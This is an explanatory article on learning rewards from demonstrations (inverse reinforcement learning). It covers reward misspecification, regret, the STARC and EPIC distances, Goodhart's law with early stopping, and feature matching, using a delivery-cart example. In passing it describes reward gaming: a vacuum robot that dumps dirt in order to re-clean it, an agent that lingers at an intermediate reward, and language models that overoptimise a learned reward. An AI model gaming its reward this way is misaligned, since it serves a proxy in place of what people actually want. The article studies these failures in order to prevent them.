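# Learning rewards from demonstrations: when an inferred reward is safe to act on

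## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations, and why might it be safer than writing one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour, such as a pilot's flights or a driver's routes, and looks for a reward function that explains it. A reward function is a rule that scores each step the agent takes, and it explains the behaviour if the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get a high total score. Researchers call the observed agent the expert and the records demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function instead, and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well, usually by trial and error.

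The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell worked out its basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the use of inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps, which they believe is its largest published application. The method drew on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on those estimates improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

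Researchers in AI safety took an interest in IRL for a different reason, as a way for machines to learn human values. A post that Owain Evans co-wrote for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, names Russell as the most notable proponent of this idea. People find it hard to write down everything they care about, and their behaviour may reveal some of what they leave out. But a machine that maximises an inferred reward also acts on any errors in the inference, so the safety of the approach depends on the assumptions behind that inference.

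### States, actions and policies

IRL models behaviour as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices in an uncertain world. For example, the agent might be a small cart that carries parcels across a campus. A state describes the cart's situation at one moment, including where it is, how much charge it has left and whether the parcel is still on board. The actions are what the cart can do, such as go straight on, turn left or wait. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next; on wet grass, going straight on might leave the cart stuck one time in ten. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that says what the cart does, or with what probability, in each state ("at the fountain, turn left").

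The reward function assigns a number to each step. To compare whole journeys, the model adds these numbers up, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

total reward = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 points counts as 10 if it happens immediately and 8.1 if it happens two steps later. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total.

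A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted at the same rate as later rewards. A cart that cuts across the grass every morning has a high occupancy on the grass. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's occupancy times its reward. The occupancy depends only on the policy and the dynamics, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected total reward under every reward function.

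A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation on which the reward may depend, such as minutes taken or metres of grass crossed. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ,

where each φ is a feature and each weight w sets how much that feature matters. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the value of a policy then depends only on the weights and on the policy's feature expectations, meaning the average total of each feature that it accumulates. This makes the inference far smaller. An early and well-known application, which they also describe, learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features. Reinforcement learning then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

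### A cart with three routes

Suppose the cart can reach its destination in three ways. Route A follows the paved path all the way round, B cuts one corner of the lawn, and C goes almost straight across it. Two features matter, minutes taken and metres of lawn crossed, and the cost of a route is

cost = minutes + w × metres.

The reward is the negative of the cost. The weight w is the number of minutes that sparing one metre of lawn is worth, and its true value is 1.

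| Route | Minutes | Metres of lawn | True cost (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 12 |

B is the best route. The expert is a courier who has steered the cart by hand for years and knows how much the lawn matters. The learner has the routes and the courier's choices, but not w.

### The inverse problem and the behavioural model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012) relays Russell's statement of the problem. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell placed the problem in a Markov decision process and asked for the reward function behind "observed, optimal behavior". They solved it first for an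 observer who knows the expert's whole policy, then for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

The courier chose B over C, which would have been 3 minutes quicker but would have crossed 6 more metres of lawn. If the courier picked the route with the highest reward, we can infer that sparing those 6 metres was worth at least 3 minutes, so w is at least 0.5. The choice narrows the range of w but doesn't determine its exact value. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration.

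Inferring "w is at least 0.5" from "took B" required assuming that the courier was choosing the cheapest route. Every method needs an assumed link like this between reward and behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. Suppose the courier had taken C. One observer could say that the courier cares only about speed (w = 0) and picks the cheapest route. Another could say that w is 1 and that the courier deliberately picks the most expensive route. Both explanations fit the trip exactly, and more trips along C would not help to choose between them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from people, cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring rewards from behaviour is impossible without assumptions about human rationality.

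Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. In the simplest, the expert always takes an optimal action. In another, called Boltzmann rationality, the expert might take any action but is exponentially more likely to take better ones, so serious mistakes are rare. A number called the temperature sets how random the expert's choices are.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, treats the expert as maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. The bonus covers future choices as well as the present one, so the model differs from Boltzmann rationality when a task has many steps, though both give the same formula for a single choice among routes A, B and C. Skalse and Abate illustrate the model with a traveller choosing a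 train. A route with several changes may be slightly faster if every connection works out, but a person who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct train, because the faster plan is more sensitive to them.

The same record can give quite different values of w, depending on the choice of model. Say the courier takes B on nine days and A on the tenth. If the courier is always optimal, A and B must be equally good, so 10 = 7 + 2w and w = 1.5. Under Boltzmann rationality, the one trip along A can be a mistake, and the nine trips along B are evidence that B is better, so w is below 1.5.

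### What hand-written rewards leave out

One reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is that people are bad at writing them. In the textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns points for cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor and rewarded an action that normally leads to one, but the robot earns more by repeating the action than by keeping the floor clean. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example alongside a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

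Other omissions involve things the designer never thought to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of open research problems, describes a robot that might knock over a vase while crossing a room. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage. Someone who specifies "perform task X" nearly always means "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", and nobody has a complete list of those constraints. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes the same difficulty in tidying a room. A business card with chewing gum on it may be rubbish or a keepsake, and clothes on the floor may belong in the wash or in the closet.

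These are thought experiments, but published rewards have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) drew up eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars, and found flaws almost everywhere. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give the car a point whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic. But a good merge also depends on the distance to the cars in front and behind, which this reward omits, so the designer has to adjust it and try again.

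A reward can also pass every test its designer runs and fail afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers usually have particular situations in mind and check that the reward produces the right behaviour there. A robot that later meets a new type of terrain maximises the same reward in a setting the designer hadn't considered. To address this, they borrow the idea behind IRL and treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

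An engineer who thinks of delivery as a matter of speed would write down minutes as the cart's whole cost, which amounts to setting w to 0. The cart would then take C every time, at a true cost of 12 instead of 9. The engineer could have noticed the omission by watching the courier, who takes B, because anyone who cared only about speed would take C. The core of the safety argument is that people respect many constraints they would not think to list, and each detour they make to respect one is evidence of it. Demonstrations can also be inexpensive to collect. Gleave and Toyer give the example of car manufacturers, which can learn from how their customers drive.

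However, the learner could infer a weight for the lawn only because metres of lawn were already among its features. When people choose the features by hand, IRL sets the weights, but the designer must still list what might matter. Neural networks can learn features from raw data, but they can only pick up what the data contain.

A robot can also misuse an inferred reward by adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a strong desire for coffee. A robot that adopted this reward would get coffee for itself. The fix is simple in principle, which is to make the robot's objective that the person does well by the person's own reward.

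### Copying a skill and finding out what someone wants

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes between using IRL for apprenticeship learning, where the aim is a policy that performs as an expert does, and using it for preference elicitation, where knowing the reward is a goal in itself.

When the goal is to perform a task as well as an expert, a learned reward can be wrong without doing any harm, provided that maximising it leads to good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. When the goal is to find out what a person wants, a wrong reward is a failure even if it reproduces every demonstration. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with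 this second goal, for which they consider it crucial that the inferred preferences match the person's true intentions as closely as possible.

A learner can match the courier's choices and still have the wrong reward. Suppose it settles on w = 0.6 for the cart. Its estimated costs for A, B and C are 10, 8.2 and 8.8, so it sends the cart along B, exactly as the courier would, and the cart's behaviour gives no sign of the error. Then building work closes B. The learner compares 10 for A with 8.8 for C and sends the cart across 8 metres of lawn, at a true cost of 12. The courier would have gone round by the path, at a cost of 10.

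Someone who only wants to copy an expert could skip the reward and use behaviour cloning, which trains a system to reproduce the expert's action in each situation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for learning a reward instead, which is that a reward can in principle carry over to circumstances in which nobody has seen the expert act. With B closed, a clone of the courier has no example to follow, but a learner with an accurate w can work out that A is now best.

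Economists make the same bet when they estimate preferences to predict the effects of an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past data contain almost no evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how the market would respond to other rates. The study found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases could not have supported that conclusion, and neither could a wrong set of preferences, even one that fitted those purchases well.

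Most of the safety argument applies to the economists' use of inferred rewards. A machine that acts on a person's behalf will meet situations that no demonstration covered, and there it can rely only on the inferred reward.

### Three groups of assumptions

Whether that reward should be maximised depends first on the expert's rationality. IRL treats the expert's choices as attempts to get what they want, so it fails if the expert misjudges the options or has another aim while demonstrating, such as teaching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observe that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a method that assumes efficient behaviour would misinterpret the delay.

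The usual models treat choices that don't fit the inferred reward as random mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume instead that the person chose well, for reasons the observer could not see. The courier who took A on the tenth day may have made a mistake, or may have known that the lawn was waterlogged. Under standard assumptions, both explanations lead to the same formula for the probability of each choice, so we can't tell from the records alone which one is right.

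Feature coverage requires that the learner's features include whatever the expert cares about, and that the demonstrations contain choices in which those features made a difference. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) tested an algorithm that infers what a person, Alice, wants from how she has left her surroundings. The algorithm could not identify side effects that she would never have caused. In one test, a vase stood far from anywhere she would walk, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that she wanted it unbroken. Similarly, if a fourth route for the cart ran through a flower bed, the learner could not infer what the flowers were worth from the courier's trips along A, B and C, however many it observed.

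## How wrong can a reward be and still be safe to maximise?

Even after watching the courier for a month, a learner will not infer exactly w = 1, and in a more complex task it will get many weights slightly wrong. Whether these errors matter depends on how much true reward a machine loses by acting on them.

### Regret as the criterion

Write J(π) for the expected total that a policy π earns under the true reward, and π* for the policy with the highest J. The regret of π is its shortfall:

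regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

A learned reward is safe to maximise if the policy that maximises it has low regret. The cart's three routes leave plenty of room for error. B is the best route for every w between 0.5 and 1.5, so any estimate in that range has zero regret, while the engineer's w = 0 sends the cart along C, with a regret of 12 − 9 = 3. There is less room for error once building work closes B, because A is then the best route and any estimate below 0.75 sends the cart along C instead, with a regret of 2.

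A regret of 3 is hard to interpret without a scale, because it would become 180 if we measured in seconds instead of minutes. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst available policies. On this scale, w = 0 has the largest possible regret because it leads to C, the worst of the three routes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret, the distance from the best policy, cannot separate an unhelpful agent from a destructive one. They propose two other reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance is catastrophic to the extent that it falls from the first towards the second. Low regret can also mislead if the worst policy is disastrous, because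 1 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies may still be a large loss.

### Why numerical closeness is the wrong test

The size of the difference between a learned reward and the true reward doesn't show whether the learned reward is safe to maximise, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose we record the cart's true rewards in thousands of minutes, so that routes A, B and C earn −0.010, −0.009 and −0.012. Reversing the signs changes no route's reward by more than 0.024, but a cart that maximises the reversed reward takes C, the worst route. We can scale down any reward that distinguishes between policies until it is as close as we like to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing the ranking.

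A learned reward that scores well on held-out data may still be unsafe to maximise. Held-out data tests the reward's accuracy only in situations like those in the data, and, as Skalse and colleagues note, maximising the reward takes the agent into different ones.

People usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and can fail a good reward if the training goes badly, or pass a bad one if its faults don't show in the test environment. The estimate w = 0.6, for example, would pass on a campus where B is open.

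### Changes that do no harm

A better measure of error would ignore changes to the reward that don't affect which policies are better. Three kinds of change have this property. In the formulas below, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, as when we count in seconds instead of minutes:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

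Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

Here S′ is the random next state, and E denotes the average over it. Suppose the cart gets stuck one time in ten when it goes straight on across wet grass. We could deduct 1 point for every attempt, or 10 points only when the cart sticks. Both deductions average 1 point per attempt, so each policy earns the same total reward on average under either scheme. If the grass dried out and the cart stuck less often, the second scheme would deduct less on average than the first.

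Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This can change individual rewards a great deal and still cancel over a whole path. Suppose the cart goes from the gate to the door in two steps, either past the fountain or over the lawn, with γ = 0.9. Let the potentials be 2 at the gate, 10 at the fountain, −20 on the lawn and 0 at the door, where the journey ends. The shaping terms add up as follows:

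Past the fountain: (0.9 × 10 − 2) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 − 10) = 7 − 9 = −2

Over the lawn: (0.9 × (−20) − 2) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 + 20) = −20 + 18 = −2

Shaping adds 7 points for moving to the fountain and takes away 20 for moving onto the lawn, but the next step reverses the effect. The potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so over T steps the total added is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the journey never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case where all states have the same potential.

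These three changes are also the only harmless ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) rely on their earlier theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if a combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

Exact agreement is a very strict standard, though. A 2022 result that Skalse and colleagues cite shows that if two rewards don't rank all policies the same way, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the rewards scores every policy the same. An imperfect learned reward will therefore nearly always favour some change that makes things worse, so we need a way to measure how much worse.

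### The STARC distance

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances between rewards. Each is calculated for a particular environment in three steps.

The first step removes shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward with a standard version of itself. One method, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling, starts from any fixed reference policy π. Let V(s) be the total that π can expect from state s onwards under the reward R. The standard version is

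c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

Averaging over S′ removes any redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the terms in V cancel the shaping. The result measures how much better or worse each action is than the reference policy's usual choice in that state.

The second step divides the standard version by its overall size, which removes differences in scale. A reward that gives every policy the same score becomes zero in the first step and stays zero. The third step measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate use the version of each reward with the smallest sum of squares. They halve the final distance so that it runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 1, when one ranking reverses the other.

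In a single choice between routes, the first step subtracts the average reward, so the true rewards −10, −9 and −12 become 0.33, 1.33 and −1.67. These three numbers can be treated as an arrow in space. The distance between the true reward and a learned reward is the sine of half the angle between their arrows.

| Learned w | Estimated costs of A, B, C | Route taken | Angle to true reward | STARC distance |
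|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, 8.8, 11.2 | B | 11° | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 10, 10, 16 | A or B | 19° | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 10, 8.2, 8.8 | B | 82° | 0.65 |
| 0 | 10, 7, 4 | C | 131° | 0.91 |

The estimates 0.6 and 1.5 miss the true weight by similar amounts, but 0.6 is almost four times as far away by this measure. It ranks C above A, although C is the worst route. Even 0.9, which puts the three routes in the right order, is a nonzero distance away, because a policy can also choose at random. Tossing a coin between B and C has a true average cost of 10.5, which is worse than A, but at w = 0.9 it appears exactly as good as A.

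The distance comes with a guarantee. Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the learned one, and J₁ and J₂ the expected totals under each. Suppose a machine moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ scores at least as well under R₂. Then for any STARC distance d there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true reward lost by the move. The bound covers every pair of policies, so it holds even if the machine optimises badly or stops halfway. This is also why w = 0.6 scores poorly even though it leads the machine to choose B. Moving from A to C looks like an improvement at w = 0.6, but it loses 2 of the 3 points that separate the best route from the worst.

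Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, with a different constant. Under this bound, some change of policy that looks like an improvement under the learned reward lowers the true reward at least in proportion to the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean that at most 10 per cent of the reward is at risk.

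### Why not EPIC?

STARC builds on an earlier distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), from Gleave and colleagues. EPIC also removes shaping first, using averages over states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen spread of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Nothing in this calculation uses the environment's dynamics. The guarantee that goes with it limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward to

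16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is larger the worse the chosen transitions cover those the optimal policies make. With γ = 0.95, 16/(1 − γ) alone is 320, so D has to be very small before the bound says much.

Skalse and colleagues object mainly to the use of ‖R‖ in EPIC's bound. ‖R‖ can be enormous even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good, so a regret that is tiny compared with ‖R‖ may be nearly the whole difference between them. Shaping can cause this. The potential of −20 on the lawn makes individual rewards much larger, which loosens EPIC's bound, but leaves the gap between the best and worst routes unchanged. EPIC also doesn't correct for redistribution, so it can put two rewards some distance apart when they rank every policy alike. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't prove that a reward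 is dangerous to maximise.

EPIC's advantage is that its upper bound on regret applies even to environments nobody has tested. Gleave and colleagues also explain why a distance that must work in every environment cannot give a lower bound. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so even a terrible reward causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem because it is calculated for one environment at a time, and the levelling method needs only samples of that environment's transitions.

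STARC also predicts regret better than EPIC in tests. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size. A different measure raised the STARC figure to 0.873. Estimates of the distance are less reliable in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards correctly, from the shaped copy to the negative of the true reward, but an error this large rules out using them to certify that a reward is safe.

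All of these distances also require the true reward, which an IRL learner doesn't have. They are mainly useful on benchmarks and in theoretical work, such as Skalse and Abate's analysis of how accurate a behavioural model must be.

### Why the strength of optimisation matters

The damage a wrong reward does depends on how hard a machine optimises it. Suppose a machine chooses among four options.

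| Option | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |

The learned values are nearly right for the first three options and badly wrong for option 4. Suppose the machine chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(k × learned value). This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to the machine instead of the expert, and k sets how strongly the machine optimises. At k = 0 the machine chooses at random and gets a mean true value of 2.75. At k = 0.3 the mean rises to about 3.06, mainly because the machine chooses option 1 less often. The mean falls to about 2.40 at k = 1, where the machine chooses option 4 about 70 per cent of the time, and tends to 1 as k grows. From a k of about 0.7 upwards, the machine would do better to ignore the learned values and choose at random.

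This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone tries to push it as high as possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and each reward as a direction. The further a point lies in a reward's direction, the better the policy scores on that reward. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces.

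An optimiser that always takes the steepest way up starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the learned reward. If this direction makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the optimiser hits a face and slides along it in a direction that still raises the learned reward but may lower the true one. It changes direction again at each further face it hits.

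The four options show this. A policy's coordinates are its four probabilities, and it reaches a face when one of them becomes zero. After we subtract the averages, the angle between the true and learned values is 64°. The steepest path starts from equal probabilities and first raises the mean true value from 2.75 to 3.43, where the probability of option 1 reaches zero. It then shifts probability out of option 2, mostly into option 4, and the mean true value drops to 3.0. Finally, it shifts probability from option 3 to option 4, and the mean true value falls to 1.

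### Stopping early

If the trouble starts when the path bends, we can try to stop there. Suppose we know that the angle between the true and learned rewards is at most θ, with θ no more than 90°. A step that makes an angle φ with the learned reward could then make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true one. If that exceeds 90°, the step might lower the true reward. This leads to the rule that Karwowski and colleagues derive, which is to stop before the first step for which

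gain in learned reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the learned reward

The size counts only the part of the reward that affects how policies compare. For the four options it is 4.58, and with θ = 64° the threshold is 4.13. The first stretch of the path gains 4.58 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The next gains only 2.16, so the machine stops before it, at a true value of 3.43, the highest on the path. If the gains shrink as optimisation goes on, as they do on the steepest path, the rule picks the point on the path where the worst case over all true rewards within the angle θ is best.

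The weak point is the bound on the angle. If we wrongly believed that θ was at most 25°, the threshold would be 1.94 and the machine would continue until the true value had dropped to 3.0. With a bound of 5°, it would continue to option 4. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that when the supplied angle is too small, the result can be as bad as optimising without any rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from occasional expensive checks of the true reward. Any estimate from demonstrations also relies on the behavioural model, so a wrong model can produce both a bad reward and false confidence in it.

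Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 on small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each run they mixed a true reward with a second, random one in varying proportions to produce ten imperfect rewards, then optimised these with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell back from its peak in 19.3 per cent of cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, and less when the angle between the true and imperfect rewards was small. The 19.3 per cent figure comes from random mixtures, and rewards learned from people may have less random errors. The paper also cites some evidence from larger systems. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, language models trained on a learned reward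 followed the same rising and falling curve, with a gentler fall when the reward model was larger or had more data.

### What kind of error does the damage?

A later paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), examines when hard optimisation merely stops helping and when it does harm. It models a measure as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and selecting for high scores does little damage. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large ones are common enough that, among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Option 4 comes top because its learned value contains a large error of this kind. We would learn little about this risk from the average error over typical cases.

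Heavy tails also weaken the popular safeguard of penalising a policy for straying from a trusted one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high learned reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

Small errors can be serious too if the agent can gain reward from them repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the agent receives a large true reward of M for reaching a final goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the learned reward also gives M/20 for being at a useful intermediate point, the agent maximises the learned reward by staying there for ever. This is a natural mistake for a learner, because an expert heading for the goal also heads for the intermediate point.

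Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) proved a more general result about rewards that depend only on outcomes, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives required in case that outcome is out of reach. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Rewards built from features are designed so that this assumption fails, since one weight for lawn applies to every route. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the information requirement would remain prohibitive.

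They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Suppose some of the agent's possible starting policies are better than others. Then, however little information the learned reward is allowed to contain, there is a reward within that limit and a strength of optimisation at which the agent does better than it would with no information. Their agent chooses policies by the same exponential formula as the machine with four options, weighted towards a safe starting set. The theorem shows only that a suitable strength exists. Finding it requires some knowledge of how wrong the reward is, just as the early-stopping rule requires a bound on the angle.

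## Can an agent do as well as the expert without finding the true reward?

Distances such as STARC compare a learned reward with the true one, which an IRL learner has no access to. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead matches the expert's feature expectations. The learner can estimate these from the demonstrations and measure its own by running its policy, so it can check the match without the true reward.

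### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of k features that the learner knows. Write w for the list of weights and μ(π) for the list of feature expectations of a policy π. The value of the policy is J(π) = w · μ(π), where the dot means we multiply each weight by its feature expectation and add the results. The length of a list such as w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. We can require w to have a length of at most 1, because scaling a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are better.

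Now take a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. The proof takes two lines:

|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w · (μ_E − μ(π))|

≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ 1 · ε

The first line substitutes the formula for J. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The weights don't appear in the result, so it holds whatever they are.

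The courier who always takes route B has feature expectations of 7 minutes and 2 metres of lawn, or (7, 2). A cart that takes B nine times in ten and A otherwise averages (7.3, 1.8). The distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so the cart loses at most 0.36 under any weights of length 1. Scaled to that length, the true weights of (1, 1) become (0.71, 0.71), and the actual loss is 0.71 × 0.3 − 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.07. The loss is small because crossing less lawn offsets most of the extra time. It would reach 0.36 only for someone who disliked delay and enjoyed crossing the lawn, in a ratio of 3 to 2.

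### How the algorithm finds a match

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to the collection and looks for new weights. Here is what happens if the cart starts with route A:

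| Round | Policies so far | Guessed cost of a minute | Guessed cost of a metre of lawn | Margin | Best route under the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.83 | −0.55 | 3.6 | C |
| 2 | A, C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.2 | B |
| 3 | A, C, B | – | – | 0 | – |

The first guess rewards crossing the lawn, because the courier is quicker than a cart on A and crosses more lawn. The cart therefore takes C. The second guess has to score the courier above both A and C, so it penalizes both minutes and lawn. The cart then takes B, which matches the courier exactly, and the algorithm stops.

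The policy is perfect but the reward is still wrong, which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows because it covers only the policy. Under the second guess, a metre of lawn counts as 0.75 minutes (0.60 ÷ 0.80) instead of the true 1, so A and C would score the same if B were closed.

In larger problems, the collection may not contain a single policy that matches the expert's average features. The learner can then pick one of several policies at random at the start of each run, so that its average features fall between theirs. Alternatively, a person can look through the collection and choose a policy, since at least one performs within ε of the expert whatever the true weights are.

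Learning to act well can therefore take less information than learning the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner that chooses which demonstrations to request does not need to learn how much worse one action is than another once it knows which is worse.

### How many demonstrations it takes

The learner only has an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, based on m demonstrations. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ when

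m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The number of demonstrations required grows slightly faster than the number of features, k, and halving ε, the allowed gap from the expert's performance, quadruples it. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total for a feature is 10. About 12,000 demonstrations are then enough to come within 1 of the expert with 95 per cent probability for 10 features, and about 27,000 for 20. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later gave a bound that grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from 10 features to 20 raises it by about 12 per cent.

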